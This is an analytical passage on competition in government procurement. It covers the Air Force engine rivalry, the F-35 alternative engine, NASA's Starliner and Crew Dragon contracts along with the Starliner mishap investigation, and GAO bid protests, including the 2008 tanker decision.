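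The buyer's own tests also revealed a problem that the rivalry apparently had not. Pratt had offered a new afterburner component as proven technology, but within four months of the contract's start, NASA tested it and found none of the benefits its supporters had claimed. Later Air Force tests gave similar results, and Pratt and the propulsion office replaced the component with another design.

The rivalry did not keep General Electric on schedule either. The firm fell further behind on its tests and reports, and the office had to postpone a major milestone by four months. Late in development, testers discovered that the afterburner could develop screech, a violent pressure oscillation that could start a fire. Camm could not explain why nobody had found the problem earlier. The office and the firm adjusted the engine, giving up some thrust, and confirmed with the pilots' command that the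 result was acceptable.

Durability is the clearest case in which competition did not give the Air Force enough information. General Electric had a reason to advertise a longer life than the F100's, but because both firms sold spare parts, neither had much reason to tell the Air Force how to make engines last even longer. Both firms resisted the method for working out how parts would fail, which came from the Air Force's own experience with engines in the 1970s and advice from its scientific board in 1976. The propulsion office could insist on the method because its staff already understood it.

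### What the contest cost, and what it may have saved

The two developments cost the Air Force about $610 million over seven years. Before full-scale development, the Air Force had to spend heavily to bring General Electric level with Pratt, and in total it spent at least $150 million more on General Electric. The overall cost was still low for engine development because both firms were modifying existing engines. An entirely new engine would have cost about $1.5 billion.

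Camm says that carrying two engines through full-scale development roughly doubled the cost, and that the benefits during development were unlikely to justify the extra cost. The benefits needed to justify it had to come during production, and he found no good estimate of them.

Other writers have been more confident. Drewes reported that the Air Force expected the new engines to cost about half as much to support as the old F100. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025), an article in the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal*, credits the contest with significant cost savings and cites Drewes. But the page it cites gives only that expected reduction, and gives no estimate of what the Air Force would have paid for an improved F100 if Pratt had never had a rival.

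The time needed to recover the cost of the competition depends heavily on that missing figure. About $380 million of the development money went to General Electric's engine. If we take the middle of each range in the table and assume that each firm powers half the flying, the new engines cost about $290 per flight hour. If the Air Force would otherwise have kept paying $585 per hour, it recovers the $380 million after 1.3 million flight hours, or roughly two years with 2,000 engines each flying 300 hours a year. If Pratt would have reached $315 without a rival, recovery takes about 15 million flight hours, or roughly 25 years. These estimates leave out engine prices, inflation and the value of having a second supplier during a strike.

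Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (2009) says only that the contest may have lowered prices. It gives the main purpose as getting more reliable engines, and there is little disagreement about that.

### Attempts to repeat it

For its next fighter, the F-22, the Air Force compared the two firms' engines in the prototypes and then chose Pratt's, rather than developing both engines fully. According to Camm, officials apparently believed that a second engine would pay for itself over a full production run, but thought the early spending would be too hard to justify to Congress while budgets were shrinking.

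The same argument arose over the F-35. Boeing and Lockheed Martin had both chosen Pratt's engine for their competing aircraft, so there was no competition over the engine. In 1996 Congress ordered work on an alternative engine from General Electric and Rolls-Royce, later known as the F136. For *The Next Great Engine War*, Amick (2005) interviewed veterans of the first engine contest for lessons the F-35 program might use. He recommended that the firms compete every year and that the buyer count support costs when choosing between them. He advised against a warranty strategy, even though many of the people Camm interviewed thought the warranty had been the key to the first contest's success.

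In mid-2005 the Pentagon gave General Electric a $2.4 billion contract to develop the F136. Four months later it withdrew its support to save money. Congress kept the program alive by adding funds that the Pentagon had not requested, including $465 million for 2009, and ordered three studies of whether a second engine would be worthwhile. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports how much competition would have to save for the government to break even:

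| Study | Savings needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office | About 12% |
| Pentagon's cost analysis group | 25% |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | 40% |

If competition saved 25 percent, as an old rule of thumb holds, the second engine would have easily paid for itself in the first study, broken even in the second and fallen well short in the third. The evidence for that rule is weak, so the studies could not settle whether a second engine would save money. The Pentagon's analysts and the Institute for Defense Analyses both thought savings were unlikely unless the firms also competed for long-term engine support.

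Supporters of the F136 wanted a second engine design for the F-35 to reduce risk as well as price. They expected the F-35 to make up as much as 95 percent of American crewed fighters by 2035, so a serious fault in a sole engine design could ground most of the force. Opponents replied that such faults were extremely rare and that two designs would produce twice as many ordinary problems.

The case for learning from a rival was also weaker in 2009 than in 1979. In 1979 the Air Force had an engine with two serious faults, a supplier that would not fix them on acceptable terms, and a competitor whose demonstrator already seemed to avoid both faults. In 2009 Pratt's F-35 engine had the usual development problems but was performing well. An Air Force general put the cost of an alternative engine at $4.3 billion through 2015, which would mostly have bought insurance against faults that nobody had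 yet found.

The Pentagon ended the F136, a decision that *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* attributes to budget constraints. The Pentagon then paid for work on adaptive engines, which can change how air flows through them to favor either thrust or fuel economy. That work might have led to another contest, but the Pentagon dropped its main adaptive engine program in the fiscal 2024 budget, before production. Development tests can show whether a new engine works, but the Air Force learned much of what it knew about Pratt and General Electric from their binding offers for production engines. Neither later program got far enough to produce such offers.

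## NASA's two crew capsules

In September 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to build spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's contract, for a capsule called Starliner, was worth $4.2 billion, and SpaceX's contract, for Crew Dragon, was worth $2.6 billion. Like the Air Force with its engines, NASA paid for two different designs all the way through development. SpaceX has carried crews for NASA since 2020. Boeing has carried one crew, in June 2024, and NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty.

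NASA calls the program Commercial Crew. After the last Space Shuttle flight in 2011, American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft. NASA wanted an American service by 2017, with each firm designing and owning its capsule and selling rides to NASA at fixed prices. NASA would certify that each capsule was safe enough for astronauts.

### Why NASA chose both firms

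NASA scored the proposals on price, how well they suited the mission, and each firm's past performance. Price counted for about as much as the other two combined, according to the official statement published by Cowing (2015) in *NASA Releases Commercial Crew Source Selection Statement*. Before asking for fixed prices, NASA had run a preliminary phase in which firms submitted hazard reports and plans for testing and certifying their designs, so it already had some idea of how well those firms understood its safety standards.

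Bill Gerstenmaier, the official who made the choice, later told Congress that both proposals were the best value and that NASA had not ranked them. In his written testimony, he cited the selection statement for the reasons. Price alone cannot explain the choice, since Boeing's contract was worth about 60 percent more than SpaceX's for the same maximum of six missions.

NASA wanted two different systems so that one could fly if the other was late or grounded (*NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026). Anything it learned about the first firm by hiring the second was a side benefit, not the reason for hiring it.

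### What NASA expected and what it got

Boeing looked like the safer choice because it had long experience in space and planned to use components that had already flown. NASA's inspector general concluded in a June 2026 audit, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, that these advantages had made NASA overconfident and led it to accept unrealistic schedules.

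| | Boeing | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Contract in 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Development and test flights | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Estimated price per seat | About $90 million | About $55 million |
| Time needed to prepare a mission | 32 months | 24 months |
| Planned start of service | 2017 | 2017 |
| First flight with astronauts | 2024 | 2020 |
| NASA certification | Not yet | 2020 |
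| Crewed flights by June 2026 | One test flight | 12 missions after certification |

The seat prices come from NASA OIG's *NASA’s Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). The auditors took each contract's total value, subtracted the cost of development, test flights and special studies, and divided the rest by 24 seats, assuming six missions with four astronauts each. These are averages from public figures, but the gap between the two companies' prices is large. SpaceX's price was well below the roughly $80 million NASA was paying for its most recent Soyuz seats, and Boeing's was above it.

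As late as 2019, it was hard to tell whether Boeing or SpaceX would do better. Both were more than two years behind schedule and had trouble with parachutes and propulsion. In June 2018, valves malfunctioned during a Boeing engine test, and in April 2019, three parachutes failed during a SpaceX drop test, destroying the test sled.

SpaceX flew astronauts in 2020, while Boeing struggled to complete test flights without a crew. According to Aerospace America, a coding error made Boeing's Starliner fire its thrusters at the wrong time on its first flight in 2019, using so much fuel that it could not reach the space station. Stuck valves prevented a second attempt in 2021. Starliner reached the station in 2022, but three of its thrusters failed on the way.

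Boeing had to pay most of the extra costs, and by 2025 its losses had passed $2 billion. As with the tanker, the fixed price protected the buyer's budget much better than its schedule.

### What the second firm taught NASA

SpaceX met NASA's certification standards under a fixed-price contract, for a little over half of Boeing's development price, so NASA had much less reason to blame the standards or the type of contract for Boeing's delays. With the Army's light truck, by contrast, all three teams fell short, which suggested that the requirement was the problem.

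This is close to yardstick competition and has the same weakness, because the two firms did not start from the same place. SpaceX based Crew Dragon on a cargo capsule that had already flown to the station many times, so the company had solved some of the problems before the contest began. NASA had also watched that capsule fly for years. Part of the difference in price and speed probably reflects this head start.

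NASA also learned very little about what was wrong with Starliner by comparing it with Dragon. The comparison showed that Boeing was behind, but not why Starliner's thrusters kept failing.

NASA got a more concrete benefit from its second supplier in the summer of 2024. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on Starliner on June 5 for a test flight of about ten days. The capsule leaked helium, and five of its thrusters shut down as it approached the station. The astronauts docked safely, but NASA then had to decide whether Starliner could take them home.

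Engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground in New Mexico and found that a Teflon seal inside one of its valves had swollen. Steve Stich, who managed the program, said the discovery raised NASA's "level of discomfort", according to The Space Review. But the thrusters on the docked capsule produced almost normal thrust when engineers fired them, and nobody was sure why they had weakened earlier.

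Because Crew Dragon was available, NASA did not have to settle whether Starliner was safe before bringing the crew home. It sent Starliner back empty in September. During the descent a different thruster failed, in the part of the capsule that carries the crew. Only one other thruster could control the capsule in the same direction, and investigators later concluded that astronauts on board would have died if that one had also failed. Starliner landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip, but NASA had no good way of knowing that in advance. They returned on a Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

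The second capsule made it easier for NASA to act on the evidence it had about Starliner's thrusters, though it added no new evidence about them. Without another way to bring the astronauts home, NASA might have had the same doubts and still put them back in Starliner.

### Faults that SpaceX could not see

NASA appointed an independent team to investigate the flight in February 2025 and released its report, with some passages blacked out, on February 19, 2026. SpaceQ (2026) reproduces the main technical findings:

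| Part | What went wrong | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thrusters in the service module, which houses most of the propulsion system | Five shut down near the station; the crew and controllers recovered four | Some of the oxidizer turned to vapor, and swollen valve seals restricted its flow |
| Thruster in the crew module | One failed during the descent | Corrosion from leftover propellant |
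| Helium system, which pressurizes the propellant | Seven of eight manifolds leaked | The oxidizer damaged the seals, which also fitted poorly |
| System for leaving orbit | It had too few backups | A design flaw that dated from early development |

The thruster fault began with heat. Each thruster burns a fuel with an oxidizer, and a small valve plug called a poppet controls the flow. When the thruster gets too hot, the poppet's Teflon seal can swell and narrow the passage. Heat also turns some liquid oxidizer into vapor, so less reaches the combustion chamber. The pressure there moves outside its normal range, and the flight software shuts the thruster off. Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, adds that the five thrusters had gone outside the software's pressure limits but had not physically broken.

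With those thrusters off, Starliner could no longer move forward toward the station and had only weak control over where its nose pointed. It could dock only after the crew and controllers recovered some of the thrusters.

Boeing and NASA had several warnings about the thrusters. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), tests before the 2019 flight had found that the thrusters might get hotter than the temperatures at which Boeing had shown they would work. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem, and the investigators concluded that it had misjudged how serious the problem was. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator since December 2025, said that earlier inquiries had often stopped before finding the real cause, and that some had settled on the wrong one.

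SpaceX could not have supplied this information because the evidence was in Boeing's test records and flight data, which SpaceX had no access to. SpaceX had something to gain from Starliner's problems, since NASA has paid it an extra $17 million to bring forward flights that Starliner was supposed to make. It therefore met Milgrom and Roberts' condition about motive, but not the one about knowledge.

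NASA was in a better position to find the faults, but it did not look closely enough. Investigators identified three root causes. The first was NASA's hands-off approach early in the program, which left the agency knowing too little about the spacecraft. The second was Boeing's poor systems engineering, which is the work of making sure that all the parts function together in the conditions they will meet. Boeing also failed to properly supervise the subcontractors it relied on.

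The inspector general's 2026 audit found that NASA had a limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulators but did not use that right, so it never fully analyzed failures that had occurred in the simulations. Howell (2026) reports in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* that NASA has accepted a recommendation to make such data available to its staff.

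A hands-off approach cannot fully explain Starliner's problems, because SpaceX succeeded under the same kind of contract. But the approach was riskier for Starliner, because NASA had no flights of an earlier version from which to learn how the design behaved.

### When the buyer needs both firms to succeed

The third root cause is the most important for the study of competition. The investigators found that the program's culture of aiming for two successful providers had led NASA to accept more risk. In NASA's announcement, Isaacman said this aim had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. NASA had set up a competition partly to protect itself against a failure by either firm, but it then became reluctant to recognize that one of them was failing.

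The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers. Some thought NASA staff had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Some saw the optimistic presentations by Boeing and program managers as lobbying. People outside the program felt excluded from important decisions. The investigators reported that selective sharing of data had increased mistrust between NASA and Boeing. One interviewee compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". According to Isaacman, witnesses routinely said that the program's managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner launched.

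NASA was also slow to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and did so only in February 2026. The category covers accidents that cost at least $2 million, the loss of a crewed craft, and most unexpected losses of control. It includes the Challenger and Columbia disasters, but also a recent incident in which a NASA research plane landed without its wheels down and nobody was hurt. Starliner had lost control near the station, and Isaacman put the cost at about $200 million, 100 times the threshold.

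Declaring a mishap triggers an independent investigation and puts the event into NASA's mishap records, where other engineers can learn from it. NASA took 21 months to do this for Starliner. According to EarthSky, Isaacman wrote to his staff that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the decision not to declare a mishap, and that the program had at first investigated itself. The inspector general blamed ambiguous rules for the delay. Both explanations could be right, since vague rules make it easier for managers to let concern for reputation influence their decision.

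The investigators made 61 recommendations. Their lessons include testing parts in conditions closer to a real mission, recording flight data more often so engineers can spot faults, and analyzing more carefully what happens when several parts fail.

An audit by NASA's inspector general provides earlier evidence that the agency was protecting its second supplier. In 2016, when NASA was preparing to order Boeing's third through sixth missions, Boeing wanted more than the fixed prices in its contract. NASA asked it to offer faster production and a more flexible schedule, then agreed to pay $287.2 million above the fixed prices. The official reason was a possible 18-month gap in flights to the space station. Several officials told the auditors that another significant reason was to keep Boeing in the program. Senior managers believed that Boeing could not continue without the extra money.

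The fear of a gap had some basis, because a SpaceX rocket had exploded on its launch pad that September and a Russian cargo flight failed in December. But the auditors calculated that simple schedule changes could have reduced the gap to three months. Five days after NASA committed the money, Boeing formally offered to sell it up to five Soyuz seats for flights in the same period. Boeing had obtained the seats in a legal settlement, and NASA bought them for $373.5 million.

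NASA never asked SpaceX for a competing offer, although SpaceX could prepare a mission eight months faster. Program officials said they saw no point in asking because SpaceX's existing terms already met their needs. If those terms were enough, it is harder to see why NASA had to pay Boeing so much for speed. The auditors questioned $187 million of the payment, though they acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight. NASA gave up some of the bargaining power that a second supplier is supposed to provide in order to keep Boeing in that role.

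A buyer can reasonably take more risk to keep a second supplier. Suppose a failed cargo flight would cost $10 billion and postponing it would cost $100 million. The buyer should fly if the chance of failure is below 1 percent. Now suppose that postponing would also drive the supplier out of business, and that having a second supplier is worth $200 million. The buyer should then fly if the chance of failure is below 3 percent. If a test put the chance at 2 percent, the buyer should postpone the flight only in the first case.

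Managers may keep the official limit of 1 percent and persuade themselves that the risk is only 0.9 percent. This leads to the same decision as openly accepting a higher risk, but nobody has to admit accepting it, and engineers who report 2 percent become a nuisance. The investigators found that NASA had misjudged the heat problem, which looks more like this kind of self-persuasion than an open decision to take a bigger risk. NASA would have found such a decision very hard to defend with astronauts on board.

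This explanation calls for caution because Isaacman was criticizing decisions made under his predecessor and had twice flown to space on a Dragon as a private customer. But the investigators had finished their report before he took office, and the 2019 audit had already found the same concern for Boeing's survival.

Schedule pressure also played a part. The launch date kept slipping a little at a time, so the program spent 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch. A program with one contractor could easily have had the same problem. The 2026 audit emphasizes NASA's early trust in Boeing more than its attachment to competition.

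NASA eventually made the right decision and sent Starliner home empty, even though some managers wanted it to succeed and the decision embarrassed Boeing in public. The wish for two providers distorted the discussion and probably helped put the astronauts on Starliner in the first place, but it did not stop NASA from bringing them home on another spacecraft.

The Air Force had a milder version of the same problem with its engines, since it valued the competition too much to drop either firm, but both firms supplied engines that worked. Only one of NASA's suppliers was flying, so bad news about Starliner threatened the plan to have two suppliers.

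### The plan for Starliner after 2026

On September 28, 2026, NASA and Boeing announced that Starliner would fly to the station without a crew in December or January. If that flight goes well, Starliner will carry astronauts in mid-2028, with Woody Hoburg in command, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). By late October, NASA was aiming to launch the uncrewed flight in January 2027.

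The uncrewed flight will carry cargo, but its main purpose is to test changes to the thrusters. Boeing has added thermal barriers and metal parts that draw heat away, and has changed the software so that the thrusters fire less often. In ground tests, these changes made the thrusters about 100°F cooler. Boeing is also redesigning the poppet but will not finish until after the January flight. Under this plan, the new valve will first fly with astronauts aboard, although Boeing must test it extensively on the ground beforehand.

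NASA also plans to order a fifth and a sixth Starliner mission, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). It had reduced these to options in November 2025. The manufacturer no longer makes Starliner's rocket, the Atlas V, and only six remain for the program, so NASA will help certify a newer rocket, Vulcan. The upgrades and the rocket work will cost NASA another $359 million, according to ABC News' *NASA ramps up support to get Boeing's astronaut capsule flying after fiasco* (2026). Three months earlier, the inspector general had questioned $127.9 million that NASA had paid Boeing for missions that might never fly, and recommended withholding further payments until Starliner was certified.

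NASA's argument for keeping Starliner has changed somewhat. The station is due to retire in 2030, and SpaceX plans to retire Dragon by then to concentrate on Starship, which is too big to dock with the station. NASA expects private companies to build new stations and wants an American capsule that can reach them. In February Isaacman predicted almost endless demand for such flights, though The Space Review doubted that the demand would come soon enough to make Starliner a good business.

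NASA has bought three more Dragon missions, with an option to buy another three. Emily B expects it to alternate between the two capsules for a while and then rely on Starliner for the station's last years. By her count, there would be only three handovers between the two firms, though NASA had once imagined dozens. After that, NASA would again have a single American capsule, with no Dragon to send if Starliner's thrusters failed.

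## Bid protests by losing contractors

In September 2014, Sierra Nevada lost to Boeing and SpaceX in a competition to fly NASA's astronauts. It filed a bid protest, a formal complaint that the buyer broke the law or its own stated rules. Sierra Nevada said that its winged spacecraft had scored about as well as Boeing's capsule and would cost up to $900 million less. GAO, which decides most such complaints, denied the protest in January 2015. It found that NASA had reasonable grounds for paying more for Boeing's proposal, which NASA considered the strongest of the three.

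Starliner's later troubles do not make that decision wrong. GAO was judging whether NASA's choice followed from its announced criteria and the evidence it had at the time, not which spacecraft would work.

### How a protest works

Only an "interested party" may protest an award, which normally means a firm that competed and would have a real chance at the contract if its protest succeeded. Boeing could protest the 2008 tanker award because it had bid (GAO, *Air Force Procurement*, 2008), but the crews who would fly the tanker could not. A firm that objects to the terms of a competition must protest them before bids are due.

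A losing firm starts by asking the buyer for a debriefing. The buyer tells the firm the main weaknesses in its proposal, the winner's overall price and rating, and the general reasons for the choice, but does not compare the two proposals point by point. Firms that bid for defense contracts can also send written questions afterward.

The firm usually has ten days to protest, but it must do so within about five days of the debriefing to get the automatic pause, which requires the buyer to stop work on the new contract until GAO decides. The buyer can override the pause by finding that the work is urgent or that going ahead is in the country's best interests.

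A losing firm has to file its protest before it has seen much evidence. About 30 days later, the buyer hands over the relevant records, including its evaluations of the proposals. These contain the winner's trade secrets, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO) issues a protective order. The protester's outside lawyers, and sometimes outside technical experts, can read the records but can't tell their client what is in them. If the lawyers find new errors, they can add new complaints, which is why GAO's tanker decision, *The Boeing Company* (2008), carries eight case numbers.

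A losing contractor is well placed to criticize the award. Its engineers have spent months on the same problem as the winner's, and they know which parts are difficult and what they ought to cost. The firm wants the contract, so it will pay people to search thousands of pages for mistakes. Its lawyers also see records that journalists and members of Congress normally could not get. But the lawyers cannot show these records to the engineers, and may not understand the technical work themselves. They can ask the engineers general questions, as long as the questions don't reveal what they have read.

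GAO must decide a protest within 100 days. GAO reports that it met this deadline in every case in fiscal 2026, apart from extensions for a government shutdown. The shutdown stopped its work for 43 days and delayed 249 open cases. GAO seldom holds hearings, and held them in only three cases in fiscal 2025.

If GAO agrees with the protester, it "sustains" the protest and recommends a remedy, such as scoring the proposals again, asking for new ones or ending the winner's contract. GAO can also recommend that the buyer repay the protester's legal costs and sometimes the cost of preparing its bid. It can't force the buyer to comply, but it has to tell Congress when a buyer refuses. One agency refused in fiscal 2025, and none did in fiscal 2026.

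### What GAO checks

That refusal came from the Air Force, and the case shows that a competition can be fair without leading to a good purchase. The Air Force wanted portable satellite terminals that could track satellites automatically and were certified for use on a military network. One firm asked whether a terminal needed the certificate by the time proposals were due, and the Air Force said yes.

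ATP Gov offered certified terminals for about $300 million. iGov Technologies offered terminals for about $180 million, but it would have to add the tracking to them and get them recertified. The Air Force chose iGov, and ATP protested.

GAO could settle this without knowing much about satellites, by comparing the Air Force's answer with the product the Air Force had bought. It sustained the protest in December 2024. The Air Force didn't dispute the facts or the law, but according to GAO (2025), it argued that rescoring the proposals would probably mean buying ATP's terminal, which cost more and had fewer of the optional features the Air Force wanted.

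ATP answered that it would have offered a different and more capable terminal if it had known that certification could wait. The protest showed the Air Force that it had asked for a certificate it did not need and had got a worse competition as a result. The information came too late to change the purchase. ATP had missed the five-day limit for the automatic pause, iGov had been working for months, and the Air Force said that stopping would harm national security.

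GAO checks whether the buyer followed its announced criteria, treated the firms equally and had evidence for its conclusions, and whether the protester could have won the contract if not for the buyer's mistakes. It generally does not second-guess technical judgments, so a buyer that carefully follows foolish criteria will usually win the protest. For example, neither bidder for the Army's light tank could have used a protest after the award to argue that the Army was buying a tank too heavy for its bridges.

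### The 2008 tanker protest

On February 29, 2008, the Air Force chose a team of Northrop Grumman and EADS to build up to 179 tankers for about $35 billion. The choice was between the larger A330 and Boeing's 767, as in the later contest. Boeing protested on March 11.

Boeing challenged almost every part of the decision. It said the Air Force had misjudged the two aircraft, got the costs wrong and treated the bidders unequally. It also complained that the Air Force had rewarded Northrop for the size of its aircraft, although the announced rules did not reward size. Boeing said it could have offered a tanker based on its much larger 777 if it had known the Air Force wanted a larger aircraft. ATP had made essentially the same complaint about the terminals.

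GAO held a hearing, and on June 18, 99 days after Boeing filed, it sustained the protest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing Wins Tanker Protest* counts seven faults in the evaluation:

| Subject | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Technical requirements | The Air Force did not apply the order of importance it had announced, and ignored the fact that Boeing met more of the optional requirements |
| Refueling performance | It treated Northrop's larger margin above a performance goal as a key advantage, though its rules gave no credit for exceeding such goals |
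| Compatibility | It could not show that Northrop's tanker would be able to refuel every type of aircraft it had to, using current procedures |
| Talks with bidders | It told Boeing that its tanker fully met a goal, changed its mind without telling Boeing, and kept discussing the same goal with Northrop |
| Maintenance | Northrop would not commit to helping the Air Force set up its own major maintenance within two years, and the Air Force dismissed this as an administrative oversight |
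| Construction costs | It made errors in estimating the cost of runways, hangars and other facilities, and based the estimate on a hypothetical plan |
| Boeing's engineering costs | It raised its estimate of these without finding that Boeing's own figure was too low |

A careful outsider can find the first two faults by reading. GAO noted in its summary, which beSpacific's *GAO Bid Protest Decision on Boeing Tanker Protest* reproduces, that the Air Force had expressly asked the firms to meet as many optional requirements as possible. Finding the compatibility fault took more knowledge of the work. A tanker sometimes has to speed away from the aircraft behind it to avoid a collision, so somebody had to ask whether Northrop's tanker could fly fast enough to do this with every aircraft on the list.

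The cost errors attracted the most attention. The Air Force had estimated each fleet's lifetime cost, including fuel and construction at air bases. Northrop's came to $108.010 billion and Boeing's to $108.044 billion, a difference of $34 million. During the protest, the Air Force conceded that it had made several mistakes in the construction costs, and after it corrected them, Boeing's fleet was cheaper.

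The concession was embarrassing, but it is weak evidence about which tanker cost less. The original gap was about 0.03 percent of the total, and nobody can forecast decades of fuel prices that precisely, so the Air Force should have called the costs equal. Boeing's lawyers helped the Air Force by finding the arithmetic mistakes, but its bigger mistake was probably to treat such a small difference as meaningful.

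GAO rejected over nine-tenths of the issues Boeing raised, based on the Pentagon's count of more than 100. A firm with that much at stake has no reason to leave out a weak argument, so GAO's lawyers had to separate the good arguments from the weak ones. They could do this because they had the record and fixed rules to compare it with.

GAO (2008) called the competition between Boeing and Northrop close and said the Air Force's errors could have changed the outcome. It stated that it took no view on the merits of the two aircraft, and it did not say that Boeing should have won. It recommended that the Air Force reopen talks, get revised proposals, choose again, and end Northrop's contract if it chose Boeing.

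That never happened. In July Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, took the decision away from the Air Force, and in September he canceled the competition and left it to the next administration. Northrop dropped out in 2010, saying that the new rules favored a smaller aircraft, and Boeing beat EADS in 2011. The protest took a little over three months, but the Pentagon took almost three more years to choose a tanker.

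### Two success rates

In fiscal 2025, GAO received 1,688 cases. It decided 380 protests on the merits and sustained 53 of them, or 14 percent, a figure that critics of protests often cite. Protest lawyers tend to cite GAO's report that 52 percent of protesters got some relief.

The difference comes from cases that end early. A buyer that sees a problem can take "corrective action", such as scoring the proposals again, and GAO then dismisses the protest without deciding it. If the 52 percent applies to all 1,676 protests that GAO closed that year, the outcomes were roughly these:

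| Outcome | Protests |
|---|---|
| Buyer took corrective action | 820 |
| GAO sustained the protest | 53 |
| GAO denied the protest | 327 |
| Protest ended without relief, usually because GAO dismissed it or the firm withdrew it | 480 |

Buyers mostly defend the cases they expect to win, so the 14 percent rate makes them look more careful than they are. GAO's lawyers sometimes help buyers decide whether to defend a case by telling both sides how it is likely to end. In fiscal 2025, GAO used this and similar methods in 53 cases and settled 91 percent of them.

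The 52 percent rate has the opposite problem. Some protesters surely have legitimate concerns, but agencies don't have to give their reasons for corrective action, and a buyer in a hurry may find it quicker to redo part of an evaluation than to defend it for 100 days. Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) nevertheless takes the rate as evidence that most protesters have legitimate concerns. Relief also doesn't mean that the protester gets the contract, because the buyer may fix its paperwork and choose the same winner.

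Protests over one flawed purchase can distort both rates. In fiscal 2023 GAO sustained 31 percent of the protests it decided, about twice the usual share. Jenner & Block's *Government Contractors Obtain Relief in More Than Half of GAO Bid Protests* attributes much of the increase to hundreds of protests over a single purchase.

Neither rate describes government buying in general, because losers protest when they think something went wrong. RAND's *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (Arena, Persons and colleagues, 2018), which Congress ordered, found that firms protested fewer than 0.3 percent of defense contracts.

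### Losers as cheap monitors

The economists Robert Marshall, Michael Meurer and Jean-François Richard argued for protests in *Curbing Agency Problems in the Procurement Process by Protest Oversight* (1994). The officials who choose contractors don't spend their own money, and some may be lazy or favor a familiar firm. Congress can't watch every purchase. Losing firms will watch without being paid, because they want the contracts, and they are more likely to complain when they find something wrong. If officials expect this, they will be more careful even in purchases that nobody protests. This added care may be the largest benefit of protests, and it doesn't appear in GAO's statistics.

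However, a firm protests when doing so benefits the firm, regardless of how much the buyer's error costs the public. Suppose a protest costs $300,000 and gives the loser a 10 percent chance of winning the contract. The loser will protest if the contract would bring more than $3 million in profit. If the contract would bring only $1 million, the loser won't protest, even if the buyer's mistake will waste $5 million. If it would bring $50 million, the loser may protest over a harmless error that might persuade GAO.

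A firm that already does the work has another reason to protest when it loses the contract to a rival, because the buyer often extends the old contract during the pause. If the firm earns $1 million a month, a pause of 100 days is worth about $3.3 million, which is more than a hopeless protest costs.

The winner may also pay the loser to drop its protest. Suppose the contract would bring either firm $20 million in profit, the protest has a 30 percent chance of moving the contract to the loser, and each side would spend $500,000 on lawyers. The loser expects to gain $5.5 million by fighting, and the winner would pay up to $6.5 million to avoid the fight. Both would therefore prefer a $6 million settlement, and the buyer would never hear about the error. Critics called such deals "Fedmail" when they arose in disputes over government computer purchases.

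Marshall, Meurer and Richard took this further in *Litigation Settlement and Collusion*, published the same year, arguing that firms can use settlements to soften competition. In their example, a firm that expects to settle makes $14 million if it wins the contract and $6 million if it loses. Winning is then worth $8 million more than losing, compared with $20 million without the protest, so both firms have less reason to bid low. The missile makers, who were guaranteed a share of the order even if they lost, were in a similar position.

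The possibility of a protest also changes how buyers behave. Officials write longer justifications and have lawyers review them, which can improve the reasoning or just make it look sound. Buyers may also prefer criteria that are easy to defend. After losing the 2008 protest, the Air Force adopted the rules that made price nearly decisive in its next tanker contest. Those rules gave a losing bidder little to challenge, but they also limited the Air Force's ability to pay more for a better aircraft.

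It is hard to say how many protests are a nuisance. Pentagon officials told the RAND researchers that firms made too many weak allegations, while companies thought protests held the government accountable. Protests of defense purchases roughly doubled between 2008 and 2016, but the share that brought relief stayed at around 40 percent. If most of the new protests had been groundless, that share should have fallen, unless buyers had also become quicker to give in.

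### Attempts to discourage weak protests

Protests to GAO have since become less common. Filings in fiscal 2025 were 39 percent below those of 2016, according to Bleicher, Broder and colleagues (2025), in *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*. Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report* (2025) says the latest drop probably came from an overhaul of federal buying in early 2025, which reduced the number of contracts. Some firms may instead have sued in the Court of Federal Claims, where SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* finds that cases rose.

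Fitzsimmons suggests in *A Year of Tension and Transparency* that fuller debriefings may be part of the explanation. Companies had told RAND that they sometimes protested because the debriefing explained so little. These companies were paying lawyers to find out why they lost, which the buyer could have told them at much lower cost.

Congress has mostly tried to make protests harder or riskier. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 raised the minimum value of a defense task order (an order placed under an existing contract) that a firm can protest at GAO from $25 million to $35 million. Congress also asked GAO for proposals to require more evidence from protesters at the start and to make unsuccessful protesters pay. GAO replied in July 2025 that it could already dismiss groundless protests, and that charging unsuccessful protesters might deter firms with good cases.

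The act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to write a rule to deter firms from protesting to keep their old contracts running. The rule would let officials withhold up to 5 percent of what such a firm is paid on the extension, and keep the money if GAO finds that the protest had no reasonable basis. A firm that takes in $10 million a month and makes $1 million in profit could lose up to $500,000 a month. If its protest cost $300,000 and GAO rejected it as baseless after one month, the firm would still come out $200,000 ahead.

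## What the buyer must already know for a competition to work

A bid protest can hold a buyer to the rules it announced, but the buyer must first write sensible rules. It must also choose the tests, interpret the results, and make the winner keep its promises. A rival firm can do some of this work, but it can help much more with some tasks than with others.

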